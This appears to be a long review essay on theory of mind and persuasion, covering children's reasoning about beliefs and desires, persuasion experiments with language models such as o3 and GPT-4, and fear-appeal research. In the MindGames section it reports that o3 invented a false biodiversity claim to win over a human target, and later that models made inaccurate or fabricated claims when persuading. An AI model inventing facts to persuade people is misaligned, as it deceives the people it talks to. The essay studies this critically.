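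Teleology implies the same asymmetry between starting and stopping. A good reason to go to the cafeteria requires both something worth having and a way to get it, so removing either one removes the reason. Wu and colleagues' results therefore show that people treat these actions as depending on two conditions, but not that people think of those conditions as mental states. To show that, an experiment would need stories in which the monkey is mistaken. If someone put grapes on the chair while the monkey was asleep, a viewer who considered only the facts would expect the monkey to go there when it woke up, while a viewer who considered its beliefs would not.

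A person who considered only the facts could still influence others, by posting Anne's parcel or opening the post office early, but would have no reason to lie. Grace's lie about the free t-shirts gave Harold no real reason to go to the south lot, so she could expect it to work only by considering how things would seem to him. Perner and colleagues accept that adults can do this, so the disagreement between their account and the causal theory matters more for children than for adult persuaders, who would usually make the same choice on either account.

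### Evidence for and against teleology in children

Perner and colleagues' evidence includes a game in which three children threw dice to collect beads. The first to fill her stack won, and players could take beads from a common store or from each other. Filling a stack and emptying it can't both be objectively desirable, so a child who thinks only about what is objectively desirable should see little point in taking another player's beads. Children who passed a false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed it.

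They also describe a more complicated experiment about a mother who keeps sweets on a high or a low shelf. Her tall son can reach both shelves, but her small daughter can reach only the low one. The mother puts the sweets on the high shelf, and the boy takes them to his room. Children were asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead. The answer is the high shelf, but most seven- and eight-year-olds said the girl's room, and most children didn't answer correctly until about 14. In a later version, the mother saw her son stooping and mistook him for her daughter. When asked where the mother thought the sweets were, children again tended to say, wrongly, the girl's room.

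Perner and colleagues argue that children work out what someone believes by asking what would be the case if that belief were true, so they should find the two questions equally hard. If the children had imagined being the mother instead, they should have remembered that her daughter couldn't reach the shelf. But a child who forgot the girl's height for any reason would get both questions wrong, so the similar errors are only weak evidence for Perner and colleagues' account.

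Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, tested a more direct prediction. If young children understand goals only as things that are objectively good, they should be as puzzled by someone who wants something bad as by someone who believes something false. The experimenters showed 61 German children, aged about two and a half to four, a puppet called Tom. Tom said, for example, that a toy monkey should tear up a frog's painting. The monkey, whom Tom couldn't see, put the painting on a shelf instead. The experimenter then asked what Tom had wanted the monkey to do.

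Of the 31 children in the younger half, 21 answered correctly about the bad desires, but only 6 passed a standard false-belief test. They were, if anything, better at reporting bad desires than harmless ones. When the analysis controlled for age, children who understood false beliefs did no better with bad desires than those who didn't.

Repeating what Tom had said is apparently not enough when children don't grasp the mental state those words describe. In a pilot study that used false beliefs instead of desires, children's performance on the repetition task correlated closely with their performance on the false-belief test. Schünemann and colleagues also suggest that young children may have avoided taking beads in Perner's game because they thought it rude or cared more about playing together than about winning.

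This evidence favours the view that children understand desires as belonging to a particular person before they understand beliefs in the same way. The younger children's greater trust in changing the monkey's desire may not be a result of this order, because adults showed the same preference and the attractiveness of the bananas could explain it at every age.

### Choosing how to make someone feel

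People also try to change what others feel, for example by cheering up a child who has broken a toy. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, studied how people choose between ways of doing this. They used the final round of the game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

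In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 300 people online and told them how a round had ended. Participants then had to make one player feel more of a certain emotion, such as guilt, envy or relief. They could reverse that player's choice, reverse the opponent's choice or leave both as they were.

To model these decisions, Chen and colleagues took an existing model of how people predict emotions. From what a player did, it infers what the player probably believed and wanted, including how much they cared about fairness and their reputation. It then compares the outcome with these beliefs and wants, and predicts how strongly the player will feel each of 20 emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues used it for choosing by calculating the predicted strength of the target emotion under each option. The probability of choosing an option is

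P(option) = exp(β × predicted strength) / sum of exp(β × predicted strength) over all options,

where β measures how consistently people pick the option with the strongest predicted effect. For example, suppose the three options would produce guilt of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 5, people choose them about 82, 11 and 7 per cent of the time. If β is 0, they choose each a third of the time.

Across the different emotions and outcomes, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.86 with how often people chose each option. The correlation was 0.46 for a version that considered only how much money the player won or lost and how this compared with the player's expectations. It was 0.12 for a version that ignored which emotion the participants were trying to produce. People therefore chose with the particular emotion in mind and considered more than money.

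In a second experiment, another 250 people designed a whole round. They set both players' choices, made the jackpot large or small, and decided whether the players would appear on television or play anonymously. Without any adjustment to β, the model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with their decisions about the players' choices. The model was worse at predicting their decisions about the jackpot, which they almost always made large. For some emotions, it predicted that the jackpot's size would make little difference, so its predictions did not clearly favor either size. Participants gave up nothing by choosing a larger jackpot, so they may have chosen it for even a slight expected gain, much as some of Wu and colleagues' participants may have chosen a second change because there was no penalty for it.

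The close fit suggests that people choose by forecasting how each option would make the player feel, but it doesn't show that they make those forecasts by thinking about beliefs and desires. Chen and colleagues point out that their method of choosing would work with any set of predictions, including those of a model without beliefs or desires. Participants also changed the players' actions directly, which a real persuader usually can't do. Chen and colleagues suggest testing interventions on beliefs or desires themselves. For example, participants could choose whether to convince a player that her opponent was going to split, an option that a model without beliefs couldn't represent.

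### Arguments that children choose or invent

Research on children's persuasion is closer to everyday influence, because the children have to decide what to say to someone who doesn't want to do something. If a mother refuses to buy a bird because she thinks birds are noisy, a child can address her objection by saying that this bird is quiet, but not by saying that it is clean.

Bartsch and London (2000) asked children aged 4 to 12 to pick the best argument for getting a character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. In a 2007 study, they and a colleague told children aged 3 to 7 about a character who refused to do something because of a belief. According to Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022), in *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, children in both studies who did better on theory-of-mind tasks were better at picking an argument that fitted the other person's opinion. In *Use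 of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument*, 253 children aged 4 to 8 tried to persuade a parent in picture stories. Older children used arguments relevant to the parent's belief more often, and understanding false beliefs predicted both choosing and inventing such arguments.

In *I can talk you into it*, Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) had children aged three to eight try to persuade a hand puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. The puppet refused up to three times, each time stating a belief that justified its refusal, so a child who wanted to continue had to think of a new argument. Children with higher false-belief scores produced a larger number of different arguments. According to Barajas and colleagues, a bare order or plea didn't count as an argument, but offering a reward or encouraging the puppet to see things differently did.

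Peterson and colleagues' *Nimble negotiators* (2018) reports two studies of 167 children aged 3 to 12, some of whom were deaf or autistic. The children tried to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. In all groups, older children used more informative arguments. In one of the studies, according to Barajas and colleagues, each child had to persuade someone to accept a loss for the child's benefit. Children who were better at recognising hidden emotions and sarcasm used a wider variety of arguments.

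Part of this improvement with age may come from better language skills. PsyPost's *children can understand falsification through evidence as early as age 4* describes an experiment in which children learned which objects turned on a light, then heard a puppet make a false claim about it. About half of the four-year-olds could give a valid argument against the claim, compared with 70 per cent at five and a half. But 90 per cent of the four-year-olds could pick out an object that would prove the puppet wrong. Many of them could therefore find a way to correct a belief before they could put the correction into words.

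### A second slice of cake

Barajas and colleagues asked whether understanding thoughts or understanding feelings matters more when children try to persuade others. They tested both in 143 Spanish schoolchildren aged 6 to 12. They assessed understanding of thoughts with stories about what one character thinks another believes, and about people who say something hurtful because they don't know an important fact. For feelings, they asked how a character would feel about being handed a medicine box that secretly contained sweets, and why a boy whose classmates mocked him might hide his sadness.

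The children then imagined being at a friend's birthday party. They had eaten their slice of a favourite cake, one slice was left, and they had to persuade the friend's mother to give it to them. An experimenter played the mother and asked for up to three arguments.

Each different argument earned a point for variety. The best argument also earned points for quality. It earned more for mentioning the other person than for mentioning oneself, and more for a mental benefit than for a material one. "My mother is not going to serve dinner for me" scored 2 out of 4 because it is about the child and food. Telling the mother that she would otherwise have to throw the cake away scored 3, and "You are an excellent cook" scored 4.

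Children who understood feelings better got higher persuasion scores, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation with understanding thoughts was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Age made almost no difference. When Barajas and colleagues considered all three together, only understanding feelings predicted persuasion scores, variety, and each measure of quality.

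A correlation of 0.32 is modest, since one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main analysis, each extra point on the tests about feelings went with 0.88 more points for persuasion. But the persuasion score is the sum of variety and quality, and the figures for those were 0.18 and 0.28, so the increase should be about 0.46.

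*Theory of mind, affective empathy, and persuasive strategies in school‐aged children*, a study of 142 children by Lonigro and colleagues, found almost the opposite. According to Barajas and colleagues, children in that study who understood thoughts better used more arguments focused on the other person, while understanding stories about emotions made no difference. Barajas and colleagues suggest that most of their own participants already understood thoughts well enough that differences no longer mattered. The participants' scores don't fit this explanation well, because the average for understanding thoughts was 2.29 on a scale they describe as running to 7, which leaves plenty of room for children to differ.

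Differences between the tests may explain more of the disagreement. In the stories Lonigro and colleagues used, thoughts and feelings come from what someone says, whereas in Barajas and colleagues' tests about feelings, the feelings come from events, such as receiving a medicine box. With 143 children, Barajas and colleagues could also have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.24 between understanding thoughts and persuasion. Understanding thoughts and understanding feelings both seem likely to be related to how children argue, but it is too early to say which matters more.

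### What the correlations can show

Together, these studies show that children who understand minds better tend to produce arguments that are more varied and take more account of the other person. We would expect this if they used their understanding to choose what to say, but other explanations are possible.

Language ability is an obvious possible explanation for the link between false-belief understanding and persuasion. A child with a large vocabulary will find it easier both to explain what Sally thinks and to come up with a third reason for eating broccoli. Barajas and colleagues gave all the children a vocabulary test to check that they were developing typically, but their main analysis adjusted only for age. Their scoring also favored children who simply like talking about thoughts and feelings. Children got more points on the false-belief test for saying explicitly what a character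 thought or knew, and more points for persuasion for mentioning a mental benefit.

Often arguing with her parents may also help a child understand other people better, because she learns what her parents object to and what changes their minds.

An experiment that taught some children about minds and then compared their arguments with those of untrained children would help to settle the matter. *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) reports an experiment that used this kind of training to make children harder to persuade. The result suggests that understanding minds can affect how children respond when someone tries to influence them. But producing an argument takes different skills, since the child has to think of something to say as well as see through what someone else has said.

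Even a successful training experiment would not show whether the children's arguments worked. In the cake task, the experimenter asked for further arguments whatever the child said, and the score depended on a coding scheme that ranked praise for the mother's cooking above the point about throwing the cake away. But a mother who hates waste might well have handed over the slice after hearing the lower-scoring argument.

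## Whether knowing the target's mind helps a persuader

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether persuaders succeed more often when they know what their target believes and wants. In its game, MindGames, people and language models try to get a target, played by a bot, to choose one of three proposals. Some persuaders are told what the target believes and wants, while others have to find out. In 2026, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, then ran two more with people as the targets.

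### A game in which telling everything fails

Suppose the proposals are policies on language models, and each can affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader wants the target to choose A and knows all nine effects. The target knows only five. In this game, which follows one of Moore and colleagues' examples, bold type marks the four effects that the target doesn't know:

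| | Safety | Speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | **Increases** | No effect |
| B | No effect | **Increases** | **Increases** |
| C | **Decreases** | Increases | No effect |

The target likes safety, speed and public trust equally. It gives a proposal one point for each of these it knows the proposal increases, subtracts one for each it knows the proposal decreases, and picks the proposal with the most points. At first C has 1 point and the others have 0, so the target picks C. If the persuader says that A increases speed and C decreases safety, A rises to 1 and C falls to 0, so the target switches to A. If the persuader instead tells the target everything, B rises to 2 and the target picks B.

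Neither of the two useful facts is enough alone, because each leaves a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. Hearing only about A's speed leaves A and C tied at 1, and hearing only about C's safety leaves all three options tied at 0. Getting the target to choose A therefore takes two changes, as in the simple model of belief and desire, but here both are changes in belief. The target's desires stay fixed, but they determine which facts will help. If it disliked speed, learning about A's speed would count against A.

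In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and can win with a single message. In the other, the persuader can't see this information and has up to eight messages to ask for it and use it.

The target in the first experiment was a bot that answered questions truthfully and believed what it was told about the nine effects, but volunteered nothing and ignored every other argument. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuader's messages into facts and questions, and fixed rules determined the bot's choice.

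### How often a persuader could win by luck

With three proposals to choose from, chance might seem to be one in three. But the target starts with a different favourite, and full information leads it to a third proposal. Of the nine effects, two are necessary for a win, two ruin it and five make no difference. If a persuader states n effects at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

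P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful effects, and the bracket is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is about 2.5 per cent for two statements, peaks at 7.5 per cent for six, and falls to 3.4 per cent for twelve. Moore and colleagues used a baseline of 10 per cent for the bot and 7.5 per cent for human targets.

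A persuader who knows when to stop could beat the 10 per cent baseline without asking what the bot knows or likes. Suppose she states the effects one by one in random order, asks after each which proposal the bot now prefers, and stops once it answers A. She wins if both necessary effects come up before either harmful one, which happens one time in six, or about 17 per cent of the time. Beating the baseline is therefore weak evidence that someone has modelled the target's mind, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't rule out simple rules of thumb.

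### What happened with the bot

The 2026 experiments used o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table gives the success rates for all three experiments, with the number of games in brackets. The human results with the bot come from the 124 people who played in the 2025 study.

| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Humans | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
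| Bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| Person with assigned values | Humans | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| Person with own values | Humans | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

o3 was about ten times as likely to win when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. The same information didn't help people, who scored slightly lower with it, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

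People may have failed to benefit because the calculation was too hard. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information and work out what the bot would choose after each possible message. Some participants won every game and others won none, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions. Many also kept asking questions whose answers were already on the screen, at a rate of 3.4 per game.

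When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 told it too much too soon. It stated 5.3 effects per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people stated 2.5 and asked 6.1. In one game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message. It later claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, but the bot counted only the direction of an effect. In another game, a human persuader asked what the bot liked and learned that it disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The persuader then pointed out that the bot's favourite proposal would increase competitiveness, and won.

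The human score of 29 per cent is well above the 17 per cent that a persuader could get by stating effects at random and stopping in time. Still, some people may have relied on trial and error of this kind. In the 2025 study, people asked about everything the bot knew and liked in roughly 40 per cent of games, but that share was much lower when the analysis left out questions such as "What is your top choice?" Their success rate rose from zero after the first message to 20 per cent after the third and 29 per cent after the eighth. This could mean that they were working out what the bot knew and liked, or that they were trying facts and watching its answers.

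The 2025 study also examined why an earlier model, o1-preview, failed. It won 78 per cent of games when it could see the bot's mind but only about 20 per cent when it couldn't. With the bot's mind still hidden, it won 60 per cent when the instructions included an example of a successful game, and 80 per cent when the format made it choose in each turn between asking a question and stating a fact. These figures are rough because there were only 20 games of each kind, but o1-preview could evidently use the bot's answers once it had them. Three models without o1-preview's step-by-step reasoning also asked more questions under the new instructions, but didn't win more often.

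Moore and colleagues regard knowing what to ask as part of theory of mind. This seems reasonable, because a persuader who understands that the target's choice depends on unknown values has a reason to ask about them. But it makes it hard to distinguish a persuader that has no causal model of the target from one that doesn't think to ask. They suggest that o3's training may have rewarded long and informative answers. A persuader in the habit of giving such answers could understand well how beliefs and desires lead to choices and still start talking too early.

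### Human targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. They received values such as "you like safety and dislike speed", and earned a dollar if they chose the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey that asked targets whether they wanted each outcome to increase or decrease.

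With people as targets, o3 no longer needed to see their minds to do well. It won 51 per cent of the hidden games in the second experiment, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders asked 1.6 questions per game, also far fewer than they had asked the bot. In both experiments, o3 did somewhat better than people when the target's mind was hidden, but the difference could be due to chance. When the target's mind was visible, o3 was clearly better.

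These results come from fewer than half of the games that people played. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice, before any message arrived, wasn't the best one by the target's values. This removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third, and another 47 and 52 games were unfinished. No persuader could have caused these exclusions, but they left very small groups to compare. Of the 83 completed games in which o3 could see the target's values, 65 were excluded. Its 94 per cent success rate is therefore 17 wins out of 18, which is compatible with a true rate from about 74 to 99 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people played several games.

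With the excluded games counted, o3 still beats human persuaders when both know the target's mind. But in the third experiment, the difference between o3's results with and without that information is no longer reliable. The rise from 43 to 94 per cent is therefore weak evidence that knowing a real person's values helped o3.

### What the bot would have chosen

To find out why people were easier to persuade than the bot, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the second experiment, when the target's mind was hidden, human persuaders won 34 per cent of their games but would have persuaded the bot in 2 per cent. o3 won 51 per cent and would also have persuaded the bot in 2 per cent. In the third experiment, with hidden and shown games combined, human persuaders won 45 per cent and would have persuaded the bot in 4 per cent, while o3 won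 66 per cent and would have persuaded it in 12 per cent.

In the second experiment, the human targets chose at least as well as the bot would have. They made the same choice as the bot 61 per cent of the time, a different but equally good one 20 per cent of the time, and a better one, judged by the full facts, 19 per cent of the time. In the policy game, for example, A is really worth 1 point to the target and C is worth 0, so someone who takes the persuader's word and switches from C to A gains a point, even without hearing both facts the bot needs. A person may also break a tie in the persuader's favour to be agreeable, which the bot never does.

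Moore and colleagues infer that persuaders in the third experiment probably changed how much targets valued the different outcomes. If so, they used the desire route, which wasn't possible with the bot. But in the second experiment, when targets had assigned values and earned money for following them, the gap between actual success and success with the bot was already 34 points for human persuaders and 49 for o3. When targets could follow their own values, the gap grew to only 41 and 54 points. Most of the gap therefore needs another explanation, and a rise of 5 to 7 points means little with so few games.

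The survey may also be a poor measure of what people wanted. In about 60 per cent of the completed games in the third experiment, the target's first choice differed from the one the survey predicted. Asking about the same values again after the game would be a better test of whether those values had changed.

Some of the conversations suggest that o3 changed beliefs that weren't among the nine effects. In a game about ocean energy, a target said that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3 replied that reefs around B's turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent, a claim it had made up and that wasn't part of the game. The claim could persuade the target without changing their values, because it linked B to something they already wanted. The calculation of the bot's choice leaves out such claims, so it can't show whether a target's values changed or the target accepted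 an invented fact.

### Whether o3 persuaded without modelling minds

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without a causal model of their beliefs and desires. They think it relies on associations between familiar arguments and success. In the hidden games with the bot, o3 often failed to find out what it needed to know, and the games with people show that it can persuade them without asking. But it could still have used a model of their beliefs and desires when it didn't ask.

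Human targets often volunteer what they know and want, as the target who cared about the oceans did. This puts a persuader in nearly the same position as one who can see the target's mind, and o3 was good at that version of the game even when the target was the bot. Moore and colleagues consider this explanation and reply that if o3 had used what people volunteered, its facts would also have convinced the bot. That reply is strong if all of o3's facts came from the game, but weaker if o3 matched invented facts to what people said they cared about.

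They also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, since it stated more effects than people did in every experiment. Their figures give this little support. In the second experiment, after controlling for who the persuader was, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of effects stated made no clear difference. o3's lead over people remained intact after controlling for both message length and the number of effects.

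When sorting the messages, GPT-4o also missed some that stated a fact about the proposals, which makes the bot harder to persuade than it should be. A person checked a sample of 74 messages and found 34 that stated such a fact. GPT-4o had missed 8 of those 34.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, offers another way to understand the difference between the bot and people. In this model, a target who is willing and able to think about a message weighs its content, and any persuasion takes the "central route". Otherwise, the target examines the message less thoroughly and responds to cues such as how confident it sounds, and any persuasion takes the "peripheral route". The routes differ in how carefully the target thinks, and either can change a belief or an instrumental desire.

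The bot could be persuaded only by the content of a message, as if it always took the central route. Moore and colleagues point out that people usually take the peripheral route because it requires less effort, so a persuader can often do without a tailored argument. They expect human persuaders to do better than o3 with targets who think carefully. An experiment could test this by giving some targets a personal stake in the choice and distracting others.

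### Producing beliefs without talking

o3's failure with the bot isn't a good guide to what current models can do, since much stronger ones have replaced it. Slater and colleagues tested some later models, including GPT-5, on a different kind of planning. The models had to produce particular beliefs in characters by moving people and objects between rooms, without saying anything to them. To make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, for instance, a model can bring him into the room, put the clock in the cupboard while he is there, send him out and then take the clock away. To make Ava believe that Liam believes this, it also has to let her see what he saw.

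Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. GPT-5 succeeded in 80 per cent of those 440, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34 per cent. The comparison group was 40 people who had passed two practice tasks. GPT-5 was the only model to do better than these people, although their success varied less between settings such as a hospital and a hotel.

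Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a story in which the goal had already been achieved. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84 per cent of the false-belief tasks, two and a half times its success rate at producing the same beliefs. For that model, being able to say what a character believes was not enough to produce the belief. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, with 77 per cent on the questions and 80 per cent on the actions. In 74 tasks, it produced the right beliefs after failing the questions about them.

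A model that can plan which events a character should witness has at least part of what a persuader needs. But the characters went wherever the model sent them, and the model could see everything that determined their beliefs. In this respect, the tasks resemble the version of MindGames that o3 was good at. They also leave out desires, so a model never had to decide whether a character lacked a belief or a desire.

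The model agents in *Mind or Message?* (2026), which analysed 160 negotiations, still had trouble inferring what their partners wanted. They nearly always reached an agreement, but on average they lost about a fifth of the value the two sides could have shared. In 77 per cent of the deals, they missed the issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and changed one factor at a time. When they changed only what the agent stood to gain, its estimate of what its partner wanted changed too. People make a similar mistake when their own opinions influence their judgement of what others think.

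### Messages written for a particular person

Outside games, a persuader who knows something about the target can tailor a message to them. Researchers have long regarded tailoring as one of the most effective strategies, and language models make it easy. But the persuader usually knows the target's age, politics or personality, which is at best indirect evidence of which beliefs or desires the target lacks.

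Results are mixed on whether tailoring a message to its target makes it more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that political messages a model tailored to people's demographic characteristics were no more persuasive than others. They tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and expected that other approaches might work better.

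Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared human and machine persuaders who had the same information. They assigned 900 Americans to debate either another participant or GPT-4 in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

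The comparison below uses debates between two people without personal information as the baseline and shows how much each other condition changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +22% | −16% to +77% |
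| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |

Only the last result is clearly different from zero. An increase of 81 per cent means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal information was the more persuasive opponent about 64 per cent of the time.

However, to find out whether the information helped, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, later found an error in that calculation. The corrected estimate is a 49 per cent increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −3 to +128 per cent, so the information may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

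The same information did not measurably help people, but they had only a few minutes to read it and use it while writing their arguments. The debates were also between ordinary participants, and Salvi and colleagues suggested including experienced debaters and campaigners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported that AI is more persuasive than experts too.

Tailoring can also make an appeal less effective if the persuader is wrong about the target. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations that addressed the recipient's own group, a different group or nobody in particular. Appeals to the wrong group did worse than general ones in both studies, while appeals to the right group raised more than general ones in only one.

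Suppose a general appeal raises £10 per person, a correctly tailored one £11 and a wrongly tailored one £8. Tailoring then raises more than the general appeal only if the persuader is right about more than two thirds of the recipients. An experiment that compared only right and wrong tailoring would find a difference of £3 per person, three times what a persuader who could send the general appeal instead would gain from knowing the target.

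Few experiments measure which mental state a tailored message has changed. Of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), only one personalised its messages, and most recorded changes in attitudes or intentions without examining the psychological processes behind them. Changing how someone feels about the persuader may not be enough to change what they do. In the charitable giving experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a model's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they decided to donate.

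### Knowing more about the person or saying more about the issue

The largest test of personalisation gave language models information closer to the contents of a person's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial level of agreement with the position and their explanation for it. In others, they also used personal details to train the model or to select its most promising replies.

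Across all methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. With so many participants, the effect is clearly real, but it is small next to the effect of the conversation itself. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

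Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised that figure to 10.6 points, the best result among eight strategies. Two of the others did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Both depend much more on the individual listener than a list of facts does.

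Strategies that led models to make more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. At that rate, knowing the participant's views had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. This comparison is rough because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or the order of its arguments. The correlation across strategies is also very uncertain.

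When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Knowing someone's views in advance may add little because people reveal so much during the conversation. Even a model given no personal information could read the participant's replies, in conversations that averaged seven turns. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. Some of this difference may come from answering a person's objections, though a conversation also takes longer and contains more claims.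 The experiment measured how much it helps to have personal information at the start, but not how much it helps to respond to what people say.

Asking first is worthwhile only if the answer would change the message. In MindGames it nearly always would, because the bot's values differ from game to game and a fact that persuades one bot can put off another. In the political conversations, many participants may not have heard the arguments, in which case the same facts would suit most of them. Extra facts did little visible harm in those conversations, whereas a single unnecessary fact could lose a game of MindGames.

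If Anne doesn't know that the post office is open on Saturdays, a persuader can tell her so without knowing anything else about her, and can safely add that it is cheap and close by. But if she is avoiding the clerk, she will stay home once she learns that he works on Saturdays. A persuader who suspects she has a reason like this should find out before listing the advantages of going.

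## Experiments that vary the motive and the belief together

If an action needs both a belief and a desire, strengthening one should have little effect while the other is missing. A researcher can test this by varying both in the same experiment. Suppose the researcher randomly splits 400 townspeople into four groups of 100. One group hears that the post office is open, another hears a good reason to send a parcel, a third hears both, and the last hears neither. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

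| Message | Share who go if the effects add | Share who go if the effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 4% |
| Opening hours only | 16% | 16% |
| Reason to send a parcel only | 16% | 16% |
| Both | 28% | 64% |

In the right-hand column, as in the ice cream example, only people with both states go. Each message raises the share who have the relevant state from 20 to 80 per cent, so 16 per cent go after one message (0.8 × 0.2) and 64 per cent after both (0.8 × 0.8). In the middle column, each message adds 12 percentage points whether or not people hear the other. The columns differ only in the bottom row, so a researcher who left out the group that hears both messages couldn't tell the two patterns apart.

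In statistics, two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If the effects multiply, giving people a reason to send a parcel brings in 12 more people per 100 among those who haven't heard the opening hours, and 48 more among those who have. The interaction is the difference, 36 percentage points. If the effects add, the increase is the same in both groups, so the interaction is zero.

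On the strictest reading of the model, a message that changes only the motive or only the belief would have no effect. But most people already have some of each, so the realistic prediction is that a message about one should have a larger effect on people who already have the other.

### Threats and remedies

The closest real tests use fear appeals, messages that warn of some harm and recommend a way to avoid it. The threat combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is to happen to the reader. Efficacy combines response efficacy, the belief that the recommended act works (for example, that a vaccine prevents tetanus), with self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out (for example, that choosing a secure password is easy). In terms of belief and desire, the threat gives people a reason to want protection, though it does so by changing what they believe about the harm. Efficacy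 is the belief that the recommended act will provide that protection.

Ronald Rogers's 1975 protection motivation theory multiplied the badness of the harm, its likelihood and the effectiveness of the response. Suppose someone thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of getting an illness whose badness they put at 100, and that a jab removes 90 per cent of the risk. The jab is then worth 0.1 × 100 × 0.9 = 9 to them. A frightening leaflet that makes the illness seem twice as bad raises this to 18. If they think the jab removes only 10 per cent of the risk, the same leaflet raises its worth from 1 to 2, and if they think the jab is useless, the leaflet makes no difference. Rogers added self-efficacy to the theory in 1983.

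Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, also describes what frightened people do when they think they can't avoid a danger. People first judge the threat, and if it seems serious, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they act to reduce the danger; otherwise, they try to reduce their fear. For example, people who have seen a warning about texting at the wheel may persuade themselves that they can do it safely, according to *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, on his blog Sciencer (2016), describes smokers who cite a grandmother who smokes two packs a day and is still healthy.

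Witte's model differs from Rogers's where efficacy is low. If a smoker is sure that he can't stop, Rogers's model multiplies by an efficacy of zero, so it predicts no motivation to stop, however frightening the message is. On Witte's model, a more frightening message could make him less likely to try.

### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently of each other and measured what people did, and six qualified. As the two-cause model predicts, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and efficacy affected behaviour only when the threat was high. When efficacy was high, the effect of a stronger threat was a *d* of 0.31, meaning that the averages of the two groups differed by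 0.31 standard deviations.

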